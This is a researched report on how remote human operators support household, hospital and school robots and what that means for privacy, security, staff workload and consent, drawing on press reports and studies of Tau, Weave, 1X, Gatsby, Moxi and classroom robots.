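Companies that sell humanoid robots have reasons to hide the work of remote operators. According to AI Productivity's *MIT Investigation*, MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that these companies often fail to disclose how much people control the robots. The same article described workers in Shanghai who opened and closed microwave doors hundreds of times a day to produce training data. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a humanoid that finished an obstacle course with two engineers steering it and two more holding a frame to catch it. The essay adds that operating these robots takes intensive training that nobody acknowledges. A hospital that believes its robot works without an operator has little reason to ask how long operators' shifts are or how the supplier checks their answers.

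### Possible remedies

Getting a second opinion is the simplest check. Suppose agents wrongly clear a robot to move in 1 percent of dangerous situations. In 10,000 such situations, one agent would make 100 mistakes, while two agents judging independently would both be wrong only once. But if 20 of the 100 mistakes came from pictures that would mislead anyone, both would be wrong about 21 times. *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments* (Kurvers et al., 2016) found that combining doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer improved accuracy only when the doctors were about equally good. A company could limit the cost by requiring a second agent only for answers that let the robot move past people.

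Replaying the last ten or fifteen seconds would give the agent some of the missing history. Lu and colleagues' experiment supports this indirectly, though it did not test remote assistants or replays. In Austin, a replay might have shown the bus stopping and its arms swinging out. It would probably also have shown several drivers passing the bus, which could have led the agent to think traffic was free to move.

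Software can rarely verify an agent's answer to a question it could not settle itself, but it could treat the answer as evidence rather than as fact. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent probability that the signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1, and agents are wrong 2 percent of the time. If an agent answers "No", the odds are multiplied by 0.02/0.98, which leaves a probability of about 16 percent, still far too high for the car to proceed. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 0.4 percent. This works only if the software's own estimate is reliable. Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an agent's answer. According to School Bus Fleet, the company told the Austin television station KXAN that it was testing with the school district to better understand stop-arm lights.

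An "unsure" button would let agents avoid guessing. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) found that people answered more accurately when they could withhold answers, though they gave fewer correct ones. The robot needs something safe to do while it waits for a decision. A car waiting behind a school bus can stay where it is, but a cart in a fire door has to clear the doorway. Agents also have to be free to use the button, and they may avoid it if their employer counts every unresolved request against their handling time.

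## Remote operators in homes

Four companies offer household robots that rely on remote operators to different degrees. When an operator does more of the work, a stranger sees inside the home for longer. Tau Robotics and Gatsby, both startups in San Francisco, send a humanoid robot to clean a customer's home and take the robot away afterward. Weave Robotics, also in San Francisco, sells laundry-folding robots that stay with the customer. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid meant to stay in its owner's home.

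| Service | What the remote operator does | Price in 2026 | Work offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | Controls one robot for the whole visit, with software handling balance and motor control | $30 for an hour at launch; by November, $60 per weekly visit or $100 for a single one, the weekly visit with two robots | Vacuuming, wiping, scrubbing, trash, light clutter |
| Weave's Isaac 0 and Isaac 1 | Takes over for short corrections, 5 to 10 seconds each on Isaac 0 | About $8,000, or about $450 a month | Folding laundry; Isaac 1 also tidies and makes beds |
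| 1X's NEO | Takes over chores the robot can't do, in sessions the owner schedules | $20,000, or $499 a month | General housework |
| Gatsby | Nothing, or the harder parts of the job, depending on the report | $150 a visit | Dishes, floors, surfaces, beds, laundry |

### Tau: one operator for each robot

Tau launched its humanoid robot cleaning service for invited customers in San Francisco in late July 2026. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported a price of $30. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, the operators are background-checked employees who work in Tau's own building. In August, chief executive Alexander Koch told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot couldn't climb stairs by itself and that people mostly decided where it should vacuum.

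By November, the software was doing more of the work. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. A person still performs the motions for making beds and folding laundry, and the robot copies them. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the operator decides when to let the robot work alone. The operator still has to watch to make that decision, so a more capable robot doesn't by itself give the customer more privacy.

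Tau requires an adult to stay home for the entire cleaning visit and accepts no keys, lockboxes or door codes, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The robot doesn't use ladders, move heavy furniture, work outdoors or touch biohazards, medication or cash. Anyone present can stop the visit, though the customer then loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. If something goes wrong, the operator can trigger a safety mode in which the robot lies down on the floor, where it can't fall on anyone but can block a hallway.

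A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning without first identifying as a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau waived the charge and offered a second visit, which went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Two visits to one apartment can't establish how reliable the service is, and Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings by then. But the stalls show that when a robot needs an operator for most of its work, a fault in the operator's equipment can stop the cleaning even if the robot is working.

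Tau's current price is not entirely clear. In December, Maxam gave it as $30 an hour, citing ABC7's earlier coverage, but Newsroom America reports that this was the rate when the reporter booked and that prices have since changed. Maxam also says that Tau usually sends two robots and now lists Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area on its website.

Koch told CBS News that Tau aims for 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning takes an hour and uses two robots, each with its own operator, Tau would need 2,000 operator hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each without breaks. Koch told KTVU (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*) that the company had eight humanoids in August and used most of them for development.

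### Weave: a few seconds at a time

Weave's first product, the laundry-folding robot Isaac 0, went on sale in the Bay Area in February 2026. It stands in one place beside a table and folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* reports that it folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved shirts by itself but needs help with pants, pillowcases and underwear. A remote specialist corrects a fold by moving the robot's arms for 5 to 10 seconds, and the robot then continues.

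Suppose a load of laundry takes an hour and needs 20 corrections of 10 seconds each. The specialist would control the robot for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with a Tau operator's full hour. This gives the customer more privacy only if the robot signals when it needs help, because a specialist who has to watch for bad folds sees the home for the whole hour.

Isaac 1, announced five months later, has wheels and can tidy a living room and make a bed. Specialists helping it may therefore see more of the home, such as a bedroom, than those helping Isaac 0, who see a laundry table and whatever is behind it. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* notes that Isaac 1 may also need remote control to finish its tasks. Weave planned to begin shipping it in the fall of 2026, starting in California.

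Some evidence suggests that Weave's customers use their robots regularly, though on a small scale. In January, the BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reported seven Isaacs in San Francisco and a folding time of 90 seconds per T-shirt. By the launch of Isaac 1, Weave claimed more than 2,000 hours of folding since February, or roughly 90 hours a week across all its robots.

### NEO: help by appointment

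1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. The robot does simple chores by itself. If it can't do a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an expert. The employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls its movements. Owners can also demonstrate a task with a headset and controllers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. No 1X employee takes part in the demonstration, but the owner has to do the chore, and more slowly than by hand.

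heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. The first year's planned production of 10,000 robots sold out within five days, but early robots from the factory went to 1X's own testing programs, including tests in homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, repeated the year-end date in July and wrote that operators would control the robot at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot on sale for $20,000 that works under an operator in a headset. With deliveries due so late in the year, paying owners have had little or no time to show how much help NEO needs.

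The best-known press tests date from 2025. A Wall Street Journal reporter saw NEO do several chores, none of them autonomously (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). In a demonstration for The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*, the robot walked through a dining room and kitchen on its own while a technician guided its hands and spoke for it. Both tests used robots built before the California factory opened, so the results are a poor guide to the version customers will receive.

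### Gatsby: two accounts of one service

According to Barrientos in *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*, Gatsby carried out its first paid cleaning on May 14, 2026. The customer had booked through an app, and Gatsby picked them at random from a waiting list. The robot spent about three hours in the apartment without a human cleaner.

PYMNTS describes the service as autonomous, with no live operator, and The Gadgeteer reports that Gatsby called the May cleaning fully autonomous. But Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* says Gatsby has clarified that a remote operator can handle the harder parts of a job. Both accounts could be true if the robot needed no help in May and the company keeps operators available for other visits. It is also easy to confuse having no human cleaner in the home with having no human operator at all. Since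 Geekspin reports a specific clarification from the company, customers have good reason to expect that a person may connect to the robot.

### Who can look into the home

Tau's robots film throughout the visit with cameras on the head and both wrists. The wrist cameras can pass within a few centimeters of whatever the robot is wiping, so they may capture a letter on a desk more clearly than a person standing in the room would see it. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, mentioned bills and receipts to CBS News as examples of what the cameras might capture.

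According to Tau's privacy policy, as quoted by KTVU, one operator sees the live video during the hour-long cleaning visit. Supervisors and support staff can view footage if a customer complains or a safety or operating problem arises. Tau's engineers and the contractors that store and process the data also have access. The Gadgeteer adds that a company that labels the footage for training Tau's software has view-only access. The live feed reaches only operator stations inside Tau's building, but the company allows remote access to stored video, which it may keep for years.

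Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and it keeps records of each job, including anything that went wrong, for seven years. Customers also grant Tau a perpetual license to the footage, and the license continues after they close their accounts. Someone who closes an account without requesting deletion may therefore leave the video with Tau. Deleting footage can't remove its influence from a model that Tau has already trained on it. Tau promises not to sell the data, identify people by their faces or build face templates, but it doesn't blur faces in the video it uses for training.

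Weave says its specialists can see only the head and wrist cameras and diagnostic information during a correction, and that it collects no audio. This assurance does not specify who can watch a recording later. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* reports that NEO's operator can see whatever the robot does in the house, and that 1X records the session for later learning. Geekspin reports that Gatsby has not fully explained what its operators can see or whether it stores video and maps, even though its robot can spend hours in a home.

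### What past breaches exposed

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published leaked images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken inside homes two years earlier. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another a child lying on a floor. iRobot had shared the images with a labeling company, whose contract workers posted them in online groups. iRobot said the robots were development models that were not on sale, and that the people who used them had agreed to the recording.

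The workers who leaked the pictures had permission to see them, so stronger passwords on the vacuums would not have stopped them. View-only access, as at Tau's labeling company, would make copying harder, but a worker can still photograph a screen. The surest way to prevent such leaks is to send fewer images, or to remove people from the images before anyone outside the home sees them.

In 2026, a man accidentally gained unauthorized access to thousands of robot vacuums, Fortune reported. A flaw in a robot fleet's online service can expose every home that uses it. An intruder who gained control of a humanoid as well as access to its cameras could move its arms, so the damage might go beyond spying.

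Tau's robots use bodies made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. In the week Tau launched, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots because of unpatched security vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS. The ban doesn't affect robots already in the country. Koch told CBS News that the cameras, networking and computers are Tau's own, which reduces the risk that a fault in Unitree's equipment would expose video but doesn't show that the rest of the robot is secure. Nobody has reported a breach at Tau.

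### What each protection can do

When 1X opened orders, it said that operators would connect to NEO only with the owner's approval, that software could blur people and that owners could mark areas the robot must not enter. Tau and Weave use other measures. The table shows what each measure could prevent if it worked as intended.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Effect on the work |
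|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approval | An authorized operator connecting without the owner's knowledge | Other people in the home, later use of the recording, and intruders who bypass the approval step | The robot waits if the owner doesn't answer |
| Blurring people | An operator recognizing a face | Letters, photographs, rooms and any frames the software misses | The operator may misjudge where a person's hands are |
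| No-go zones | The robot entering a room | Views through an open door or in a mirror | The room stays dirty |
| Indicator light | People failing to notice that an operator is connected | Recording itself, and people who can't see the light or don't know what it means | None |
| Camera cover | Any picture while the cover is closed, even if an intruder has control of the software | Everything the cameras see once work begins | The robot can't do visual work with the cover closed |
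| Disabled microphone | Recording of conversations | Everything visible | The operator can't hear someone shout "stop" |

Blurring hides people only when the software detects them. If a child is in view for ten minutes, the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the software misses the child in 1 percent of them, 60 of the 6,000 pictures would show the child clearly. Blurring also protects privacy better if the robot does it before sending each picture, because neither the operator nor a labeling company then receives the clear version. If only the operator's screen blurs the picture, the company may still store the original.

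Tau keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can mark other rooms, areas or objects as off-limits. The operator receives these instructions before the visit and has to follow them. Software that blocked the robot from entering marked rooms would protect customers if the operator forgot, but a robot that had lost its position could still enter. Closing the door keeps the robot out and blocks its view, provided the robot can't open it.

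Isaac 1 can physically disable its cameras when it is not in use. This is the strongest protection for the many hours a day when an owned robot is idle, because it doesn't depend on anyone following a rule. It can't protect privacy during a correction, because the specialist needs to see the camera images. An owner who wants privacy while the robot works has to combine measures such as putting documents away, closing doors and refusing access to the bedroom.

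Companies could also collect less video. A robot can use simple motion sensors to detect when someone enters a room, and turn on its cameras only when it has work to do. It could store video in the home and send an operator only the seconds needed for a correction. These measures would make little difference in a Tau-style service as long as an operator has to see everything the robot does, and keeping video in the home would leave the company without the training material it wants.

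Tau's microphones are disabled for privacy, but this can make visits less safe. The operator can speak to people in the room but can't hear them reply. If the robot is about to step on a cat, the resident has to get the operator's attention visually or stop the visit some other way. Giving the resident a handheld stop button would solve this without recording any conversation.

### People who never agreed

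Guests have probably not read the terms available to the person who booked the cleaning or bought the robot. Google advises people with home cameras to consider telling their guests about them, and notes that local laws may require a notice or permission. This advice suits household robots even better, because a guest can sit out of view of a fixed camera, but a robot may turn or follow them.

Guests may also not realize that a person is watching them through a robot. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, which is mainly about public spaces, points out that people may not know whether a remote operator or built-in software is controlling a robot. Guests who feel at ease around a robot vacuum might speak or dress differently if they knew that a person was watching, and an indicator light helps only if someone explains to them what it means.

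Children can't give meaningful consent to such terms, so a parent decides for them. A child who later objects can't remove their pictures from a model that a company trained years before. The physical risk is more immediate. Goldberg told CBS News that a humanoid can fall, thrash while getting up and hit someone nearby, and that "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby". Koch replied that Tau's technicians watch to keep people and robots apart. They need to see the child to do this, so hiding people from the operator completely could make a home less safe.

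Nannies, cleaners and home carers may find it harder than guests to avoid the camera, since they could lose their job if they leave the room. A carer may be filmed for hours because their employer accepted the terms. The recording could also show how quickly they work or when they sit down, and a company might use it to train a robot for similar work. Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that Tau might someday offer home health care. The cameras could then record patients who are undressed, confused or unable to refuse being filmed.

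Housemates can disagree about a robot too, and so can tenants and landlords. Tau lets anyone present stop a visit, but this doesn't help people who are out or don't know about the rule. Google suggests that landlords consider making tenants the account holders for smart devices in rented homes. For a cleaning robot, that would put the tenant rather than the landlord in charge of bookings, no-go areas and deletion requests.

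A company could let anyone who was filmed request deletion, not only the customer. Tau's promise not to match faces across visits would make a guest's images harder to find, but if the guest gave the address and time of the visit, staff could delete the relevant minutes without building a database of faces. More simply, a household can schedule the robot for a time when only people who have agreed to it are home.

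### What customers get for the footage

Koch believes that Tau expands the market, because many of its first customers had not regularly used human cleaners. Aron Frishberg, Gatsby's chief executive, argues that unpaid housework takes time from the people who have the least to spare. A slow robot with an operator may already be useful to someone who can't bend down to scrub a bathtub. Weinzierl adds that cleaning jobs have high turnover and a high risk of injury. An operator in a control room avoids the lifting and the chemicals, but not the fatigue of wearing a headset for hours.

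Tau says that filming is "why the service is priced the way it is". A rough calculation supports this. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. If it worked 20 paid hours a week for two years, the machine alone would cost about $24 an hour. At the launch price, that leaves $6 an hour for the operator, the staff who bring the robot, and repairs. Tau is probably accepting a loss on each visit to gain data and experience. The chief executive of one data company estimates that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, PYMNTS reports.

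A customer can reasonably accept that exchange if the company explains it beforehand, but it is harder to justify for a robot that costs $8,000. New Atlas objects that Weave markets Isaac 0 much like a fully autonomous product, even though buyers are also helping to test and improve it. Weave does disclose the remote help, so the complaint is about emphasis. Open Forum criticizes such products more broadly for arriving with great fanfare, limited abilities, hidden privacy risks and remote workers whom customers never see.

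Making the workers visible would also help customers judge the price. An hour with a Tau robot includes an hour of a person's labor in San Francisco. Moving that work to a country with lower wages could make the service cheaper, but the live video would leave the building where Tau now keeps it. Koch told CBS News that he expects to phase operators out around 2028 or 2029, while PYMNTS writes that Tau has no stated plan to do so. Customers who accept surveillance because they expect it to be temporary therefore have only the chief executive's estimate of when it will end.

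Public rules for these services are at an early stage. In August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, told staff to draft a permit system for commercial humanoid robots, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Their resolution states that California has no comprehensive framework for such robots. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council asked who would be accountable when something goes wrong. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, wants the permits to help the county track job losses, fires and other safety problems. He said they are not meant to put guardrails on the technology.

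## Supervision in hospitals and schools

In a hospital or school, trained staff are usually close to the robot while it works. But other people nearby may be too ill to step aside or too young to understand what it is doing, and the institution is responsible for them as well as for its employees. When a robot gets stuck and the vendor's remote staff can't free it, the nearest nurse, porter or teacher has to do so. These employees are paid to do other work, and in effect receive nothing extra for supervising the robot.

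### Moxi and its support staff

Moxi, a one-armed delivery robot made by Diligent Robotics in Austin, Texas, carries medicines, lab samples, supplies and small equipment between hospital departments. *Jetsons-style robots are invading Chicago-area hospitals, amid worker shortage* (Schencker, 2022) describes a typical delivery. A nurse calls the robot with a tablet app, opens a drawer with a staff badge and puts the item inside. Moxi opens security doors along its route by holding its wrist up to the badge reader. The two robots at Elmhurst Hospital, near Chicago, together made about 1,800 deliveries a month, or roughly 30 a day each.

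By January 2026, nearly 100 Moxi robots had completed more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals, according to Serve Robotics (2026). Serve, which makes sidewalk delivery robots, bought Diligent that month for $29 million. It still owned Diligent on December 3, when the medical technology company BD (2026) announced it was exploring pharmacy robots with Diligent.

Diligent Robotics' job advertisement *Technical Support Specialist* (2026) describes a remote team in Austin that monitors the fleet day and night, troubleshoots problems as they happen and contacts the hospital when necessary. If staff can't solve a problem at the first attempt, they send a detailed report to another department. The company's undated advertisement *Clinical Robot Associate* describes a second group of employees, who watch and assist the robots inside hospitals. Applicants don't need an engineering background,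 but they must be able to lift 40 pounds and be good at calming people down.

Diligent has not published how often either group steps in, whether per delivery, per hour or per mile. It is also unclear whether the remote specialists can drive a robot directly or only give instructions to its software.

The company's published totals don't fill this gap. Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* reports that Moxi has ridden elevators by itself more than 125,000 times. That figure excludes failed attempts and rides for which a passer-by pressed the button. The article also credits the fleet with saving over 575,000 hours of staff time, or about 35 minutes per delivery, although the average task takes the robot only 20 to 26 minutes. According to Schencker, the walk a nurse avoids takes 10 or 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a million deliveries would save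 250,000 hours, minus the time staff spend loading, unloading and helping the robot.

Diligent began rolling out Moxi 2.0 in August 2026. According to The Robot Report, it has ten times the onboard computing power of the first version, interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and can run for up to 18 hours a day. Chief executive Andrea Thomaz said the first version often had to move cautiously in busy corridors. Diligent says Moxi 2.0 can handle more unusual situations without help, but it has not released intervention rates for the two versions, so outsiders cannot check the size of the improvement. The advertisement for people to monitor the fleet around the clock also dates from August 2026.

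### When nurses have to help

The best-documented failure of a Moxi program took place at MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state that had 14 of the robots in five hospitals at the peak of its trial. Nurses told Proof News that Moxi called for help when it faced elevator buttons and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. At Tacoma General, one robot followed a nurse into an elevator and wedged her into a corner, so she had to ride to the robot's floor before she could get out. Good Samaritan Hospital gave up its robots in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025, when managers told staff that the robots were not getting much use. Administrators also concluded that the robots made no financial sense, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

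By a rough calculation, delivery robots can save hospital staff time even if they need occasional help, but not if an employee has to accompany them all day. Suppose each of Elmhurst's 1,800 monthly deliveries saves a nurse a ten-minute walk, or 300 hours in total. If 5 percent of deliveries need five minutes of help from staff, that help takes 7.5 hours a month, and at 20 percent it takes 30. An employee who walks beside a robot for ten hours a day uses up all 300 hours. Good Samaritan's nurses seem to have recognized this when they joked about their robot's human handler.

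Average times also don't show how much harm a single failure can do. Nurses at Good Samaritan stopped giving Moxi blood samples because a robot lost between floors might reach the lab too late for the samples to be usable, and they would then have to draw blood again from critically ill patients. Once staff make the urgent deliveries themselves, the robot has little left to do. One nurse said that she and her colleagues had used Moxi most often to send candy to other floors.

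These accounts come from a few nurses at one hospital group, and other hospitals have had better results. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed that they still used it, and the rest didn't reply. Children's Hospital Los Angeles has expanded from two robots to three and told The Robot Report that use grew by more than 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of California, San Diego, told Proof News that health workers inevitably end up babysitting robots, for example by charging them or freeing them when they get stuck. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, based on fieldwork with service staff and mobile robots at three Danish hospitals, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) also found that robots could add to the staff's workload. People often expected too much of the robots. She recommends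 that hospitals decide clearly who is responsible for the robots and employ dedicated support staff. Otherwise, everyone who passes a stuck robot can reasonably assume that someone else will deal with it.

### Why wards react differently to the same robot

Hospital wards can respond differently to the same robot. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied an autonomous delivery robot in a US hospital through observation and interviews. Staff on the post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborns, made the robot part of their routine. Staff on the medical units resisted it because they had little tolerance for interruptions, felt that it created more work than it saved, and had to deal with breakdowns when people and clutter blocked its path.

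The robot was Aethon's TUG, according to the blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*. One post-natal worker called it "my buddy", while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it couldn't detect whether it had arrived at a good time. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* also attributes the difference to the post-natal unit having fewer critical situations and a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients and was always there to load linen onto the robot. That unit therefore already had someone with time to supervise the robot.

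A robot can work equally well in two parts of a hospital but disrupt staff much more in one than in the other. Helping it for two minutes may not matter to a worker waiting for linen, but a nurse preparing an infusion has to stop, deal with the robot and then remember where she was. A hospital that tests a robot only on its calmest ward will probably underestimate this disruption.

Warmbein and Sehn (2025) measured interruptions directly, on a nuclear medicine ward at LMU University Hospital in Munich. Patients there stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment because they are radioactive. Over seven months, the researchers first introduced an app for patients' requests, and then JEEVES, a robot originally built as a moving hotel minibar, which brought water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes. Observers followed one nurse per shift for six shifts in each survey period and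 recorded 3,444 walks. Nurses and service staff filled in 172 questionnaires about their workload.

The robot and the app had no direct effect on stress, walking distances or radiation exposure, though the share of short walks grew over time. Staff gave interruptions a median rating of 4 on a 20-point scale, and the rating stayed between 2 and 6 throughout the study. Warmbein and Sehn point out that explaining the technology to patients and setting up the app created new work. The study had no comparison ward. Planned treatments also make this ward unusually orderly, so the result may not hold in an emergency department.

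The Munich robot also had far more supervision than an ordinary hospital could afford. Operators from its manufacturer were scheduled to be on the ward for nine or ten hours a day, six days a week. In the last month they stepped in only in an emergency, but the robot still never worked there without them. Patients sent 657 requests through the app in six months. About three-quarters of these, or roughly 19 a week, were for service items, so the operators were scheduled for about three hours on the ward per service request. The study doesn't report how often they rescued the robot. A hospital would need that figure to decide whether its own staff could take over.

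### Elevators, fire doors and emergencies

At Elmhurst in 2022, Moxi could not yet use the elevators, so it waited beside them and asked aloud for help. Relying on passersby costs the vendor nothing and can work well in a busy lobby, but at three in the morning there may be nobody to hear the robot. A remote specialist can see that it is waiting but can't press the button unless the hospital has connected its elevators to the robot's software.

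Remote help also depends on the building's network. Thomaz told Roberts (2022), in *Interview with Andrea Thomaz (co-founder of Diligent Robotics)*, that the company had "no clue how terrible hospital WiFi was going to be", which is why Moxi has its cellular backup. An elevator's metal walls block radio signals, and losing the connection there is particularly bad because people may be sharing the small space with the robot.

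The researchers kept the Munich robot to one of the ward's two corridors because they couldn't guarantee that it would get through the fire doors. Many hospitals hold such doors open with magnets that release when the alarm sounds. A robot in the doorway needs to receive the alarm and have a safe fallback that gets it out of the way. Elevators often go out of normal service during a fire, so a robot may be stranded on the wrong floor with a patient's medicine. The ward then needs another way to get the drug, and someone has to know that the robot is carrying it.

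Medical emergencies give staff even less time. A nurse would see a team rushing a patient down a corridor long before a technician in another city could. Moxi weighs about 300 pounds, so staff need to know how to stop it and roll it aside without calling anyone. Staff in Munich received training in error messages and emergencies. A hospital would have to repeat this training for new employees and temporary night staff, who are the least likely to have attended the first session.

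Visitors can hold up a robot too. In one of Moxi's early trials, people on a skyway in a Houston hospital regularly delayed it by 10 or 15 minutes to take selfies, Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum. Rerouting the robot through an empty hallway two floors down solved the problem without an operator having to intervene on every trip.

### Patient privacy and security

The early version of Moxi had open containers. According to Roberts, hospitals wanted to know who had taken an item out, which limited what the robot could carry, so Diligent added locked drawers that open only for authorized badges. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* reports that some of Aethon's TUG robots require an ID and a fingerprint. These locks protect the medicines and leave a record of who collected them, but they don't limit what the robots' cameras capture.

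Diligent's remote specialists must complete training in HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. In the early trials, Moxi did not enter patients' rooms, which kept its cameras away from the most private scenes. Patients still pass through corridors in hospital gowns or on trolleys. Like guests in a home with a robot, they may never have agreed to its cameras, and they are less able to leave than guests are. Blurring faces would barely hinder most rescues, since a technician can tell, for example, whether a bed blocks the way without seeing who is in it.

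Hospitals also have to decide what else the vendor may do with the data. On an earnings call in March 2026, Serve's chief executive said that owning Diligent would help the company collect indoor navigation data and improve its models. A hospital that agrees to remote support may also supply training data to a street delivery company, unless its contract forbids it.

Some hospital robots are designed to let a remote person see patients. AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-meter robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring a patient water or guide them to treatment. When a doctor is the operator, seeing the patient is the purpose of the call, and the doctor already has a duty of confidentiality. If the robot gets stuck on the way out, the hospital has to decide whether a technician may use the same camera.

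An intruder can take over a robot through the same connection that a supervisor uses to help it. In April 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five vulnerabilities in the server software that manages Aethon's TUG robots. An attacker could have used them to control the robots or look through their cameras. Aethon fixed the flaws with software updates. A hospital therefore needs someone to keep track of the robots' software and to disconnect the fleet quickly if necessary, which neither the nurses nor the vendor's technicians can do alone.

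### Three uses of robots in schools

Schools use robots in three ways, and the remote operator may be a sick child, a hidden researcher or a vendor's technician. The table shows typical arrangements, which vary by product and school.

| Use | Who supervises | What the teacher must do when it fails | What the system may record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telepresence robot | The absent pupil operates it, and the teacher looks after it in the room | Reconnect, recharge or move it, and make sure the pupil gets the missed work | Connection times, and video and sound if the product stores them |
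| Social or teaching robot with a hidden operator | The operator, usually a researcher | End the session and give the child something else to do | Video, speech, test answers and the operator's commands |
| Delivery or cleaning robot | A caretaker, sometimes with the vendor's remote staff | Keep pupils away, stop the robot and call the caretaker | Maps, routes, faults and sometimes camera images |

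#### A pupil as the remote operator

A telepresence robot carries a camera, a microphone and a speaker so a pupil at home or in hospital can take part in lessons. Some models have wheels and a screen that shows the pupil's face. Others, such as AV1 from the Norwegian company No Isolation, sit on a desk and turn their heads. The pupil controls the robot by direct teleoperation while following the lesson, which is demanding for a child who is ill.

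*Virtual Inclusion via Telepresence Robots in the Classroom* (Newhart, Warschauer and Sender, 2016) studied five homebound children who attended school through telepresence robots. It collected accounts from 61 people: the five children, five parents, ten teachers, 35 classmates and six administrators. The robots helped the children overcome their isolation, and classmates came to treat the robot as the child. With five cases and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the robots improved attendance or learning. It also wasn't designed to measure how often a teacher had to stop the lesson to help.

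That missing figure matters because a teacher can't attend to the robot without leaving the rest of the class. If reconnecting it takes five minutes and 25 pupils wait, the class loses more than two hours of pupil time. A classmate can do simple jobs such as plugging in the charger, but a child shouldn't have to carry a heavy robot up the stairs. The teacher also may not be able to tell a frozen connection from a pupil who has fallen asleep. A light that shows whether the pupil is connected would help the teacher spot a frozen connection, and a quick message to a parent would help if the pupil is asleep.

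A telepresence robot also sends video of the classroom to the absent pupil's home, where a parent or sibling near the tablet may see a classmate struggle to read aloud. No Isolation says that AV1 doesn't store video, but somebody at home can still film the screen. The school therefore needs an agreement with the absent pupil's family and has to tell the other families what the robot transmits.

#### A hidden operator behind a teaching robot

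Researchers often test social robots with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person chooses some or all of the robot's words and movements while participants believe the robot is acting alone. This lets researchers study how children respond to an ability before engineers have built it.

*Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (Vogt, van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the largest trials of a teaching robot, which used a small part of this method. The researchers taught 34 English words to Dutch children aged about five or six over seven lessons. Of the 194 children, 54 worked with a tablet and a robot that made illustrative gestures, 54 with a tablet and a robot that didn't, and 54 with the tablet alone. The other 32 had no English lessons. The robot ran mostly by itself, but a researcher had to signal when a child had spoken, because speech recognition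 for young children was too unreliable.

All three taught groups learned more words than the children without lessons, but the robot groups did no better than the group with only a tablet. On this evidence, a school would have had to supervise a robot without any extra gain in vocabulary. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since the study, so a current robot might not need the researcher's signal.

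Researchers have rarely measured the mistakes that hidden operators make. *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments published between 2001 and 2011, in schools and elsewhere. In 72 percent of them, the operator handled speech or language for the robot. Fewer than 4 percent reported measuring the operator's errors, and about 5 percent reported training the operator beforehand. When a teacher reads that a robot responded well to children, the responses may therefore have come from a person whose skill is unknown.

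Hiding the operator from children creates a further problem, because a child may tell a robot something they wouldn't tell an adult, such as that someone at home hits them. The operator hears it, so the school needs to agree beforehand whom the operator must inform. Parents should know about the operator before they give permission. Researchers usually explain the deception to participants afterward, in words that a young child can understand.

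#### Robots that clean and deliver

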